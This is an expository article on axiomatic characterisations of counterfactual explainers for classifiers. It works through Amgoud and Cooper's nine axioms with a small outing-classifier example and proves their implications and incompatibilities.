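# Axioms for counterfactual explainers of classifiers and the explainer families they characterise

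## What is a counterfactual explainer, and why specify one by axioms?

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes how the decision could have been different. The decision comes from a classifier, a function that takes a description of a case (a loan applicant, a patient, a day out) and assigns it to one of a fixed number of classes. A counterfactual explainer is a function that takes a classifier and one input and returns feature values that bear on how that input could have been assigned to another class. Demand for such explanations comes largely from the people affected by the decisions, who, as the psychologist Ruth Byrne has argued, often prefer to hear how they could get a better outcome.

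The usual example is a refused loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, imagined an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use a similar example in which Alice earns $20K and would have qualified with $35K. But one could also tell Alice that she would have got the loan if her income had *not been* $20K.

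Both sentences are counterfactual, but they make different claims. "Had it been 35K" gives Alice a value to aim for. "Had it not been 20K" identifies her income as the obstacle without offering a replacement. If Alice takes it as a guarantee, it means that any other income would have changed the decision, which is false if the bank also refuses people who earn $15K. The 35K sentence would still be true in that case. If the bank's form has only two boxes for income, low and high, the two sentences are equivalent. Asking for "a counterfactual" therefore doesn't specify which kind of explanation Alice should get. Amgoud and Cooper set out precise conditions that one could impose on an explainer, and prove which explainers meet which conditions.

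### Inputs, queries and explainers

The setting is discrete, with a finite set of *features*, each taking finitely many possible values (at least two), and a finite set of at least two classes. A *literal* is a feature paired with one of its values, such as (income, 20K). A *partial assignment* is a possibly empty set of literals in which no feature occurs twice. If it has a literal for every feature, it is an *instance*, or complete input.

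A *classifier* κ assigns each instance exactly one class, and every class is assigned to at least one instance. Since there are at least two classes, the second condition guarantees that for every instance x, some other instance has a different class, so there is always some way the decision could have been different.

A *query* Q consists of the features, their values, the classes, a classifier κ and the instance x whose decision is to be explained. An *explainer* L maps each query to a set L(Q) of partial assignments. This definition does not tie the output to any change of class, so all further constraints have to come from the axioms. It also allows two outputs that are easy to confuse. L(Q) = ∅ means that the explainer returns no explanation, while L(Q) = {∅} means that it returns one explanation, the empty assignment.

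An explainer that outputs partial assignments can express that a feature value must change without giving its replacement. In *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), an explainer instead returns complete alternative inputs, for example a customer identical to the real one except for an income of $50,000 instead of $45,000 and no remaining debt. Lim, Prade and Richard (2025), in *Ranking counterfactual explanations*, call such an input a counterfactual *example* and reserve "counterfactual explanation" for the feature values in which it differs from the original. "Had your income not been $20K" does not fit naturally under either definition, because it does not describe a customer. With partial assignments, {(income, 20K)} can represent a value that must change and {(income, 35K)} a value that must be adopted, but readers need to know which explainer produced the set to interpret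 it correctly.

### Nine possible outings

Amgoud and Cooper use an example small enough to check by hand. A classifier selects where to take a friend based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. It selects the beach on hot days, the mountain on mild days if the friend likes climbing or on freezing days if the friend likes skiing, and the cinema in all other cases.

| Instance | Temperature | Activity | Class |
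|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | hot | climbing | beach |
| x2 | mild | climbing | mountain |
| x3 | freezing | reading | cinema |
| x4 | freezing | skiing | mountain |
| x5 | freezing | climbing | cinema |
| x6 | hot | reading | beach |
| x7 | hot | skiing | beach |
| x8 | mild | reading | cinema |
| x9 | mild | skiing | cinema |

Two features with three values each make nine instances and sixteen partial assignments: the nine instances themselves, six single literals, and the empty set.

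Most of the later definitions use two operations on an instance. The first is overwriting, where **x↓E** is the instance obtained by writing the values in E into x and leaving every other feature unchanged. For example, x2 is a mild day with a climber, and its decision is the mountain. Overwriting x2 with {(temperature, hot)} gives x1, whose decision is the beach, and overwriting it with {(activity, skiing)} gives x9, whose decision is the cinema. If x already has all the values in E, then x↓E is x, and if E is a complete instance, then x↓E is E.

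The other operation, **x⊖E**, yields the set of instances that differ from x on exactly the literals in E, that is, all y such that x \ y = E. For example, x2⊖{(temperature, mild)} is {x1, x5}, the two instances that keep the climber and change the weather. Changing every literal of x1 gives x1⊖x1 = {x3, x4, x8, x9}. If E is part of x, the number of instances in x⊖E is the product, over the features in E, of the number of other values each feature can take. If E contains a literal that x lacks, x⊖E is empty, as with x1⊖{(temperature, mild)}. Some axioms place a condition on every member of x⊖E, and that condition holds automatically when the set is empty.

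For Alice, x↓{(income, 35K)} is her application with the income changed to 35K, and x⊖{(income, 20K)} is the set of all applications that differ from hers only in income.

A literal is *core* to a class if every instance of the class contains it, so the core literals of a class are the intersection of its instances. In the table, the beach instances x1, x6 and x7 share only one literal, (temperature, hot), which is therefore the beach's only core literal. The mountain instances x2 (mild, climbing) and x4 (freezing, skiing) share no literals, so the mountain has no core literal. Neither does the cinema, whose instances x3, x5, x8 and x9 include two temperatures and all three activities. A cinema day is never hot, but core literals don't capture this link between cinema and temperature because they only include values that are always present.

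A literal can be core to a class without guaranteeing it, although heat does both for the beach. *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022), where the notion of a core literal appears in its present form, uses a college admission rule as an example. Every admitted candidate has passed the entrance exam, so passing is core to admission. But passing doesn't guarantee admission, because the college rejects a first-time applicant who passes but has neither work experience nor a good grade average.

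### Axioms, theorems and benchmark scores

In this literature, an axiom is a condition, stated for all queries, that an explainer either meets or fails. The simplest, Success, requires that L(Q) ≠ ∅ for every query Q. An explainer violates it if even one query, on any classifier, has no explanation. Amgoud and Cooper give nine such conditions, and no explainer can satisfy them all because some of them conflict.

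The usual alternative to axioms is to run explainers on a few datasets and compare scores, such as how few features their explanations change. Those scores hold only for the models and data tested. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score how much each feature contributed to an output, gives three reasons to use axioms. First, a proof that a method satisfies an axiom holds for any dataset. Second, when two methods disagree, deciding which is correct usually means deciding which axioms one prefers. Third, suitable axioms make it possible to prove that several methods that look different are the same. The survey covers a different kind of explanation, but the second reason applies to Alice's case. No benchmark will settle whether she should hear the 20K sentence or the 35K sentence, because they answer different questions. Amgoud and Ben-Naim had a more practical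 complaint. Explainers had done well on the existing metrics, but other researchers had still found counter-intuitive results from Anchors and LIME, two well-known methods that build explanations from samples of inputs.

A *representation theorem* goes further than checking explainers one at a time. It is a proof that the explainers satisfying certain axioms are exactly those of some stated form. A good example is in the 2022 paper, which deals with reasons for a whole class instead of a single instance. Three of its axioms are these:

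- Feasibility: each reason for a class is part of some instance of that class.
- Representativity: each instance of a class contains some reason for that class.
- Coherence: reasons for two different classes never fit together in one instance.

Together, the three axioms imply that a reason *guarantees* its class, although none of them requires this directly. Let R be a reason for the beach, and suppose some instance containing R had another class, say cinema. By Representativity, that instance would also contain a reason for the cinema. It would then contain reasons for two different classes, which violates Coherence. So every instance that contains R is a beach instance. Conversely, if an explainer returns only sets that guarantee the class, and enough of them to cover every instance, then all three axioms hold, so the axioms characterise exactly the explainers of this form.

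Amgoud and Ben-Naim then add a fourth axiom, Irreducibility, under which a reason has no superfluous literal. The four axioms establish that the reasons come from among the minimal guaranteeing sets and cover every instance. Amgoud and Ben-Naim's claim that only one explainer satisfies them, the one that returns *all* the minimal guaranteeing sets, is too strong. For example, take three yes/no features a, b and c, and let the class be positive when a and b are both yes, or when a is no and c is yes. The minimal guaranteeing sets are {a yes, b yes}, {a no, c yes} and {b yes, c yes}. Any instance that contains the last set also contains one of the others, so an explainer can leave the last set out and still satisfy all four axioms. Amgoud and Cooper's five families of counterfactual explainers are similarly loose, since an explainer belongs to a family if its outputs are always among those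 of the family's largest explainer.

### From reasons for a class to counterfactuals

The 2022 paper has ten axioms. One group leads to the guaranteeing sets just described, and the other leads to subsets of a class's core literals, which are the literals that every instance of the class contains. In the admission example, passing the exam is a reason of this second kind for admission, but rejection has no core literals, so its only such reason is the empty set. An explainer therefore cannot always return a reason (Success), never return an empty reason (Explainability) and use only core literals (Coreness), which is one of the paper's incompatibilities. These three axioms reappear in the 2026 list, with Explainability renamed Non-Triviality, and the other six axioms in that list are new.

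*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) came in between and studies explainers that use only a sample of the possible inputs. It also has ten axioms. One of its representation theorems is close to a restatement of two of them, Feasibility and Validity. Feasibility requires an explanation to be part of the instance, and Validity requires that no instance in the sample contains the explanation and has a different class. The theorem is that an explainer satisfies both exactly when its outputs are always parts of the instance that guarantee the instance's class within the sample. The classification of conflicts took more work. Among the sets of axioms that include Feasibility and Validity, the paper identifies all five minimal conflicting sets and all five maximal compatible ones. An explainer that always returns nothing satisfies one of the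 compatible sets, which contains seven of the ten axioms, so counting axioms is a poor way to rank explainers.

In 2025 Lim and colleagues observed that researchers had put a lot of effort into axiomatic definitions of explanations for why a decision came out as it did, but none into counterfactual ones. This is slightly overstated, because Amgoud and Ben-Naim had already presented their core-literal reasons as counterfactual reasoning, in which the classifier would not assign the class if the literal were absent. But those reasons concern whole classes, and counterfactual explanations for an individual applicant still had no axiomatic definition. Lim and colleagues offered a formal definition and some properties that follow from it, then concentrated on ranking the candidates. Amgoud and Cooper presented their nine axioms in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents.

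### Two clashes of terms

Amgoud and Cooper use "sufficient reason" for feature values that are sufficient for a *different* decision. Most of the neighbouring literature uses it for values that are sufficient for the current decision. For Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, a sufficient reason is a minimal part of the instance that guarantees the decision it already has. On the hot day with a climber, {(temperature, hot)} is a sufficient reason in Darwiche's sense because it guarantees the beach, while {(temperature, mild)} is one in Amgoud and Cooper's sense because it rules the beach out. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), a failed essay and a failed interview are together a sufficient reason for a college applicant's rejection. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, report this older usage,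 as does *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), and Amgoud's own papers of 2022 and 2024 follow it. Both 2026 papers also call a set that guarantees the current decision an *abductive explanation*, which avoids the ambiguity.

The meaning of "necessary reason" also varies, though more subtly. For x3, the freezing day with a reader, the decision is the cinema. It changes to the beach if the day turns hot but stays the cinema if the day turns mild. Darwiche counts the freezing temperature as a necessary reason because *some* change to it flips the decision, whereas Amgoud and Cooper do not, because they require that *every* change flips it. The abbreviations GSR and GNR also refer to different notions, standing for "general" sufficient and necessary reasons in Darwiche's tutorial and "global" ones in Amgoud and Cooper's paper.

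Axioms for explainers are also easily confused with Judea Pearl's axioms for causal counterfactuals, which apply to structural causal models, where equations fix how each variable depends on the others. A typical question, from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is whether a patient's headache would still have gone if the patient had not taken the aspirin. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) describes three axioms. Effectiveness means that a variable set to a value takes that value. Composition means that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Reversibility rules out multiple solutions arising from feedback loops. The three hold in every causal model, and together they are complete. They are laws about which counterfactual statements are true, so one cannot choose among them, whereas a designer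 of explainers has to choose among Amgoud and Cooper's conditions.

A query also contains no causal model. Overwriting x with E changes the values in E and holds everything else fixed. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) notes that the literature often presents counterfactual explanations as causal counterfactuals anyway, and discusses a bank that tells a refused applicant that £5k more in salary and two pets would have secured the loan. That may be true of the bank's model, but buying two pets would reduce the applicant's capital, another of the model's inputs, which the explanation holds fixed.

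## What does each of the nine axioms demand and rule out?

Amgoud and Cooper sort their axioms into three groups. Success, Non-Triviality and Equivalence could apply to any explainer. Feasibility, Coreness and Sceptical Validity are meant for explanations about something present in the input, such as "had your income not been 20K". Novelty, Strong Validity and Weak Validity are meant for explanations about something absent from it, such as "had it been 35K". Formally, though, one can test any partial assignment against any axiom, and this has an odd result for Sceptical Validity.

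One example is x3, the freezing day with a friend who likes reading, for which the decision is the cinema. The two features in the outing table share no values, so {hot} can stand for {(temperature, hot)}, and {freezing, skiing} for the corresponding pair of literals.

### Success, Non-Triviality and Equivalence

Success requires at least one explanation for every query Q, so L(Q) ≠ ∅. For x3, the output {{hot}} passes and ∅ fails. The output {∅} also passes, because it contains one explanation, the empty one, and Success places no condition on what an explanation contains. Guidotti's (2022) survey and benchmark, *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, uses a looser notion, in which a counterfactual is "not available" if the method fails to find one. A benchmark can report how often this happens, but a single failure violates Success.

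Non-Triviality requires ∅ ∉ L(Q), so every explanation has at least one literal. For x3, {reading} passes and ∅ fails. Without this axiom, an explainer could return only the empty explanation for every query and still satisfy Success, Equivalence, Feasibility, Coreness and Novelty. But a non-empty explanation can be just as useless. For x1, the hot day with a climber, {climbing} passes Non-Triviality even though the friend's favourite activity makes no difference on hot days.

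Equivalence requires that instances with the same decision get the same explanations. Formally, if two queries Q and Q′ differ only in their instances, x and x′, and κ(x) = κ(x′), then L(Q) = L(Q′). Suppose an explainer returns every new value that would change the decision by itself. For x3 it returns {hot} and {skiing}. For x8, the mild day with a reader, it returns {hot} and {climbing}. Both are cinema days, so the explainer violates Equivalence. If it returned only {hot} for all four cinema days, it would satisfy Equivalence on those days.

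Equivalence suits explainers that describe a whole class, but few people would require it of an explainer for individual applicants. Guidotti's survey includes a weaker property, stability, under which similar instances with the same decision should get similar explanations. Equivalence implies stability because it requires identical explanations for all instances with the same decision, whether or not the instances are similar.

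### Feasibility and Coreness

Feasibility requires E ⊆ x for every explanation E in L(Q), so an explanation can contain only values that the input has. For x3, {freezing} passes, but {hot} and {freezing, skiing} fail because x3 contains neither hot nor skiing. Only four of the sixteen partial assignments pass: ∅, {freezing}, {reading} and x3 itself.

Amgoud and Cooper count Feasibility among their new axioms, but Amgoud and colleagues had already used the same formula, E ⊆ x, in 2024 for explanations of why a decision was made. In those explanations, E is the part of the input that supports the decision, whereas in a counterfactual explanation it is the part that would have to change. The name can also mislead, since Guidotti lists "feasibility" as another term for both plausibility (the new values resemble real data) and actionability (the person can change the features concerned). An explanation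 that satisfies the axiom need not have either property. For example, a person's age is part of the input, but nobody can change it.

Coreness requires E ⊆ Core(κ(x)), so an explanation can contain only literals shared by all instances of the class. For x1, {hot} passes because every beach day is hot. Theset {climbing} is also in x1 but fails because x6 and x7 are beach days without a climber. For x3, only the empty explanation passes, since the cinema class has no core literals. The rationale is that an instance lacking a core literal of a class cannot belong to that class. In the college admission example from *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, "passed the exam" satisfies Coreness as an explanation of an admission, but a good grade average does not, because some candidates get in without one.

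### Novelty

Novelty requires E ∩ x = ∅, so an explanation E cannot contain any value that the input x already has. Since x3 contains freezing and reading, {reading} and {freezing, skiing} fail, while {skiing} passes.

Nine of the sixteen partial assignments satisfy Novelty for x3, since each of the two features can be missing or take one of two new values. Of these nine, only ∅ also satisfies Feasibility. The four sets that satisfy neither axiom are x4, x5, x6 and x8, the complete instances that share exactly one literal with x3. Each has one old value, which Novelty excludes, and one new value, which Feasibility excludes. Novelty is therefore not the negation of Feasibility.

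Without Novelty, an explanation could include any number of values that the instance already has. For example, overwriting x3 with either {skiing} or {freezing, skiing} gives x4, but only the first set consists entirely of changes. In general, if E satisfies Novelty, the literals of x↓E that are missing from x are exactly those in E. Each altered instance then corresponds to exactly one explanation, which one can recover by comparing it with x. Lim and colleagues and Guidotti define an explanation as the set of changed values, so their explanations satisfy Novelty automatically.

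Novelty does not guarantee that the decision changes. For x3, {mild} satisfies it, but a mild day with a reader is still a cinema day. Novelty also allows unnecessary changes. For x1, {mild, reading} satisfies it and changes the decision from beach, but {mild} would have been enough. None of the nine axioms requires explanations to be short.

### Three ways to require a change of class

The three validity axioms compare classes. Each takes the explanation E, picks out some instances, and requires that none of them has the class of x. They differ in which instances they pick out:

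- Strong Validity: there is no y such that E ⊆ y and κ(y) = κ(x). It covers every instance that contains E.
- Weak Validity: κ(x↓E) ≠ κ(x). It covers only the instance obtained by writing E into x.
- Sceptical Validity: κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for every y in x⊖E. It covers the instances that differ from x on exactly the literals in E.

The table lists these instances for six possible explanations of x3. An explanation fails an axiom when its cell for that axiom contains a cinema day, shown in bold.

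| E | Strong: instances containing E | Weak: x3↓E | Sceptical: x3⊖E |
|---|---|---|---|
| {hot} | x1, x6, x7 | x6 | none |
| {skiing} | x4, x7, **x9** | x4 | none |
| {mild} | x2, **x8**, **x9** | **x8** | none |
| {freezing, skiing} | x4 | x4 | none |
| {reading} | **x3**, x6, **x8** | **x3** | x4, **x5** |
| {freezing} | **x3**, x4, **x5** | **x3** | x6, **x8** |

{skiing} passes Weak Validity because the decision would be the mountain (x4) if the friend liked skiing and the day were otherwise the same. It fails Strong Validity because a skier goes to the cinema on a mild day (x9). {hot} passes both because every hot day is a beach day. For Alice, Weak Validity means that an income of 35K would have got her the loan with the rest of her application unchanged. Strong Validity means that no applicant with an income of 35K is refused.

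Strong Validity becomes easier to satisfy as explanations get longer, because fewer instances contain a larger set. For x3, {skiing} fails but {freezing, skiing} passes, because x4 is the only instance that contains both literals. Any complete instance from another class passes for the same reason, and adding literals to a passing explanation never makes it fail. Under Weak Validity, adding a literal can make a passing explanation fail. For x3, {skiing} passes but {mild, skiing} fails because it leads to x9.

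Strong Validity also depends on x only through its class. {hot} passes for x3, so it passes for every cinema day. The axiom's formula differs in two ways from that of the 2024 Validity axiom of Amgoud and colleagues. It rules out the class of x instead of guaranteeing it, and it covers all instances instead of a sample.

Weak Validity requires the classifier to give x↓E a different class from the original input. The applied literature usually calls this condition validity, and Guidotti defines a valid counterfactual instance in the same way. Existing methods do not always meet it in practice. Ignatiev and colleagues tested three methods on tree ensembles and small neural networks, asking each for one input with a different prediction in 3,755 cases from 21 datasets, and checked the results against the model. DiCE, which is designed to return varied counterfactuals, succeeded in all cases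 but one for the tree ensembles and in every case for the networks. Growing Spheres, which searches outwards from the original input, succeeded in every case for the trees and 98.3% for the networks. The optimisation method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell succeeded in 92.2% and 89.4% respectively. These counts combine two kinds of failure that the axioms separate, since returning an input with the old class violates Weak Validity, while returning nothing violates Success.

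Sceptical Validity is meant for explanations that list the feature values to remove but not their replacements. For x1, {hot} passes because the only instances in x1⊖{hot} are x2 and x5, the mild and the freezing day with the same climber, and neither is a beach day. {climbing} fails for x1 because hot days with a reader or a skier are still beach days. For x3, {reading} fails because replacing reading with climbing gives x5, which has the same decision as x3. Replacing reading with skiing would change the decision, but the explanation doesn't include a replacement.

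Two explanations can each satisfy Sceptical Validity while their union fails. On x2, the mild day with a climber, changing the temperature alone always changes the decision, as does changing the activity alone, so {mild} and {climbing} both pass. Their union {mild, climbing} fails because changing both can produce the freezing day with a skier, which is another mountain day. Conversely, a set can pass when part of it fails. For x1, {hot, climbing} passes although {climbing} does not. The explanations that satisfy this axiom therefore cannot be found by testing single literals and combining the results.

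### Why Sceptical Validity often holds vacuously

The set x⊖E is empty whenever E has a literal that x lacks, because only literals of x can be changed. No instance can then violate the condition, so E satisfies the axiom. This is why the first four rows of the table have "none" in the last column. For example, {mild} satisfies Sceptical Validity for x3 even though changing the day from freezing to mild leaves the decision unchanged, at cinema. Amgoud and Cooper say the axiom ensures that an explanation "surely leads to a change in a decision", but that is true only if the explanation is part of x.

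Every explanation that satisfies Sceptical Validity for x3 does so vacuously. Of the sixteen partial assignments, the twelve that are not part of x3 all satisfy the axiom. The four that are part of x3, including x3 itself, all fail because x9 differs from x3 in both features and is also a cinema day.

Adding Feasibility solves the problem by excluding the twelve sets. Adding Coreness does too, since it is stricter. Unless one of them is added, Sceptical Validity does not constrain explanations that contain a new value. Amgoud and Cooper list it as satisfied by explainers that return only new values, but they remark in the proof that these explainers satisfy it "in a trivial way", so it should not count in their favour.

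Strong and Weak Validity have the opposite limitation. If E is part of x, then x itself contains E and x↓E is x, so E always fails both axioms. Sceptical Validity can therefore be a real test only for sets that automatically fail the other two.

### Which axioms follow from others

Proposition 1 of Amgoud and Cooper lists six implications. Each has a short proof, where E is any explanation the explainer returns for x.

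1. Coreness implies Feasibility. A core literal belongs to every instance of the class, and x is one of them.
2. Coreness and Non-Triviality together imply Sceptical Validity. E contains at least one core literal, every y in x⊖E lacks it, and so no such y has the class of x.
3. Sceptical Validity implies Non-Triviality. The only instance in x⊖∅ is x, so ∅ could pass only if κ(x) ≠ κ(x).
4. Weak Validity implies Non-Triviality. Since x↓∅ is x, ∅ would again require κ(x) ≠ κ(x).
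5. Strong Validity implies Weak Validity. The instance x↓E contains E, so Strong Validity already covers it.
6. Novelty and Non-Triviality together imply Sceptical Validity. A non-empty E that shares no literal with x is not part of x, so x⊖E is empty.

The second and sixth implications have the same conclusion, but it holds for different reasons. In the second, x⊖E contains instances and they have other classes, while in the sixth, x⊖E is empty, so the conclusion holds vacuously.

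Non-Triviality is necessary in both. An explainer that always returns {∅} satisfies Coreness and Novelty, but it violates Sceptical Validity.

Weak Validity also implies Sceptical Validity, which the list omits. If writing E into x changes the class, then it changes x, so E is not part of x and x⊖E is empty. Strong Validity therefore implies Weak Validity, which implies Sceptical Validity, which implies Non-Triviality. Despite its name, Sceptical Validity is weaker than Weak Validity, even though it places a demanding condition on explanations that are part of x.

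None of these three implications can be reversed. For x3, {skiing} passes Weak but not Strong Validity, {mild} passes Sceptical but not Weak Validity, and {freezing} passes Non-Triviality but not Sceptical Validity. Feasibility does not imply Coreness either, since {climbing} passes Feasibility but not Coreness for x1.

### Testing explanations one at a time

Seven of the nine axioms (Non-Triviality, Feasibility, Coreness, Novelty and the three validity axioms) each state a condition that every explanation in L(Q) must meet on its own. Checking whether {skiing} is an acceptable output for x3 under any of them requires the classifier and x3, but not the explainer's other outputs. Of the remaining two, Success concerns the output as a whole, and Equivalence compares the outputs for two queries.

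For any selection of the seven axioms, each query has a collection of partial assignments that meet every selected condition. An explainer satisfies the selected axioms exactly when it never returns anything outside the collection for each query. The largest such explainer returns the whole collection every time. For x3, selecting only Novelty gives a collection of nine sets. Adding Weak Validity reduces it to five, and replacing Weak with Strong Validity removes {skiing} and leaves four.

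Several of Amgoud and Cooper's representation theorems have this form. The existence of a largest explainer is immediate in each case, so the theorems' contribution is a recognisable description of the explanations it returns.

The argument also works when no explanation meets the selected conditions. For example, no explanation can meet both Feasibility and Weak Validity, so the largest explainer that satisfies both axioms returns nothing for any query. An explainer that always returns nothing satisfies all seven axioms on single explanations, and it satisfies Equivalence because all its outputs are the same. It violates only Success, so every conflict among the nine axioms involves Success.

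Earlier lists had more axioms that require an explainer to return something. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, Completeness requires every core literal of a class to appear in some reason for that class. Amgoud and colleagues use the same name for a stronger condition: the explainer must return every part of the instance that guarantees the instance's class within the sample. Only one explainer satisfies this condition together with their Feasibility and Validity. The 2026 list has no such axiom, so it characterises families of explainers instead of single ones. It also has no counterpart to the earlier Coherence axioms, which compare explanations of two different classes. Checking Coherence requires more than one explanation, as does checking diversity, which is how much the explanations in a set differ.

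Returning fewer explanations can violate both Success and Equivalence. If an explainer returns {{hot}} for all four cinema days, deleting {hot} from the output for x8 violates Success, because x8 then has no explanation, and Equivalence, because the other three days still have one.

Equivalence also makes some of the other axioms stronger, because an explanation returned for one instance must also satisfy them for every other instance of the same class. If an explainer satisfies both Feasibility and Equivalence, each explanation it returns must be part of every instance of the class. The explanation therefore consists of core literals, so the explainer also satisfies Coreness. For example, {climbing} satisfies Feasibility for x1, but Equivalence would force the explainer to return it for x6 as well, where it violates Feasibility because x6 has no climber.

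Weak Validity and Equivalence together imply Strong Validity. Suppose the explainer returns E for x, and some instance y contains E and has the same class as x. By Equivalence, the explainer also returns E for y. Since y already contains E, overwriting y with E leaves its class unchanged, which violates Weak Validity. In the outing table, an explainer that returns {skiing} for x3 would also have to return it for x9, where the friend already likes skiing and the decision is still the cinema.

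## Which axioms cannot hold together?

Every conflict among the nine axioms involves Success, because an explainer that always returns nothing satisfies the other eight. Amgoud and Cooper prove in their Theorem 1 that seven combinations of the other axioms leave some query without an acceptable explanation, and so conflict with Success. (The 2024 axioms of Amgoud and colleagues look different at first, because two of their five conflicts do not mention Success. But both include a completeness axiom that implies it.)

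| Axioms that conflict with Success | Where the conflict occurs |
|---|---|
| Feasibility, Weak Validity | every query |
| Non-Triviality, Feasibility, Novelty | every query |
| Non-Triviality, Coreness | a class whose instances have no literal in common |
| Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Feasibility | a class whose instances have no literal in common |
| Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | an instance with no part whose replacement always changes the class |
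| Novelty, Strong Validity | an instance x such that every instance sharing no literal with x has the class of x |
| Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Novelty | a class whose instances, taken together, contain every literal |

An axiom has to hold for all queries, so one classifier for which the axioms cannot all hold is enough to prove an impossibility, and Amgoud and Cooper's proofs use only that. The right-hand column gives the feature a model must have for each conflict to arise, which matters to anyone who only has to explain one particular model.

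### Two conflicts that no classifier escapes

Feasibility and Weak Validity conflict on every query, since writing part of x back into x changes nothing.

Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty also conflict on every query. Feasibility requires every literal of E to be in x, while Novelty requires that none of them are. Only the empty explanation satisfies both, and Non-Triviality excludes it.

Because of these two conflicts, no single set of literals can express both sentences that Alice might hear about her loan. An explainer could return {(income, 20K)} and {(income, 35K)} together, but it would then violate both Feasibility and Novelty, because each axiom applies to every explanation in the output. A designer who wants to give Alice both sentences therefore needs two explainers, each with its own axioms.

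### Five conflicts that depend on the classifier

Non-Triviality and Coreness conflict whenever a class has no core literal, as with the mountain and the cinema, because Coreness then allows only the empty explanation, which Non-Triviality forbids. *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* contains two explainers for whole classes that handle this differently. For the rejected college applicants, a class with no core literal, one returns the empty reason and so satisfies Success, while the other returns no reason at all and so satisfies Non-Triviality.

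This conflict is hard to avoid when there are only two classes. Suppose a bank either approves or refuses each loan, and both classes have a core literal. Every application then contains at least one of these two literals. If the literals belonged to different features, or to one feature with a third value, an application could contain neither. They must therefore be the two values of a single feature, and that feature alone decides every loan. If a bank's decisions depend on more than one feature, at least one class has no core literal.

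Replacing Coreness with Equivalence and Feasibility still leaves a conflict. For the mountain day x2 (mild, climbing), Success and Non-Triviality require a non-empty explanation, and Feasibility requires it to be part of x2. Equivalence requires the same explanation for the other mountain day, x4 (freezing, skiing), but x4 shares no literal with x2, so the explanation violates Feasibility there. This conflict occurs on exactly the same classifiers as the previous one. Equivalence and Feasibility together imply Coreness, and if every class has a core literal, an explainer can return one for each class and satisfy all the axioms in both combinations.

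Feasibility and Sceptical Validity conflict, which is the problem with Alice's 20K sentence. Suppose the bank's form asks only for income, with boxes for 15K, 20K and 35K, and the bank approves only 35K. Feasibility then allows only two explanations of why the bank refused Alice, ∅ and {(income, 20K)}. The empty explanation changes nothing, and replacing 20K could give 15K, which the bank also refuses, so neither explanation satisfies Sceptical Validity.

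Amgoud and Cooper prove the same point with a slightly larger classifier, which is also useful for the other conflicts. Feature a can be 0 or 1, feature b can be 0, 1 or 2, and the classifier returns 1 only when a = 0 and b = 1.

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **a = 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Take the instance with a = 0 and b = 0, whose class is 0. It has four parts, and Sceptical Validity rejects each of them:

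- The empty part leaves the instance as it is, in class 0.
- Changing a gives a = 1, b = 0, which is in class 0.
- Changing b can give a = 0, b = 2, which is in class 0.
- Changing both gives a = 1 with b = 1 or b = 2, and both of these are in class 0.

The only way to reach class 1 is to change b to 1 specifically, and an explanation made of old values cannot specify that.

Novelty and Strong Validity conflict on the same classifier, for the instance with a = 1 and b = 1, which is also in class 0. Strong Validity excludes any set of literals that some class-0 instance contains. Each literal on its own appears in a class-0 instance, as does every pair except a = 0 with b = 1. Strong Validity therefore leaves only that pair, which Novelty excludes because the instance already has b = 1.

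In general, the two axioms conflict for an instance x exactly when every instance that shares no literal with x has the same class as x. If some E satisfies both axioms for x, then giving each feature missing from E a value that x does not have produces a complete instance that shares no literal with x. Its class differs from that of x because it contains E. Conversely, if some instance y shares no literal with x and has another class, then y itself satisfies both axioms as an explanation of x. For a = 1, b = 1, the only instances that share no literal with x are a = 0, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 2, and both are in class 0. Classifiers with many features and many values will often avoid the conflict, since x then has a great many such instances and only one needs to have another class. But using that instance as the explanation may require Alice to change every entry on her form.

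The last conflict is between Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty. Amgoud and Cooper show it with two binary features, f1 and f2, and a classifier that returns 1 when f1 equals f2. The instances (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both in class 1, so Equivalence requires them to have the same explanations. Novelty then requires each explanation to avoid the literals of both instances. The two instances together contain all four possible literals, so only the empty explanation remains, which Non-Triviality forbids.

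The conflict does not arise for a classifier if each class has some literal that none of its instances contains. A bank's classifier could plausibly meet this condition, for example by always refusing applicants in the lowest income box and always approving those in the highest. The explainer can then return the highest income to everyone who was refused and the lowest to everyone who was approved.

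The axioms can hold together on the outing classifier in the same way. Suppose an explainer returns only {hot} for every mountain and cinema day, and only {mild} for every beach day. No mountain or cinema day is hot and no beach day is mild, so on this classifier the explainer satisfies Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Novelty and all three validity axioms (Sceptical Validity only vacuously). It violates only Feasibility and Coreness. The other three combinations in this group cannot hold on the outing table, because the mountain has no core literal and no part of x3 satisfies Sceptical Validity.

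### Two conflicts imply the other five

The implications among the axioms reduce the seven impossibilities to two. Feasibility and Sceptical Validity cannot hold together, nor can Novelty and Strong Validity.

Two of the reductions use only implications from Amgoud and Cooper's Proposition 1. Coreness implies Feasibility, and together with Non-Triviality it implies Sceptical Validity. An explainer that satisfied Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness would therefore also satisfy Feasibility and Sceptical Validity, but no explainer can satisfy both of these along with Success. Novelty and Non-Triviality together also imply Sceptical Validity, so no explainer can satisfy them along with Success and Feasibility.

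Two more reductions use implications that Proposition 1 omits. Weak Validity implies Sceptical Validity, so the conflict between Feasibility and Weak Validity reduces to the one between Feasibility and Sceptical Validity. Equivalence and Feasibility imply Coreness, so their conflict reduces to the one between Non-Triviality and Coreness.

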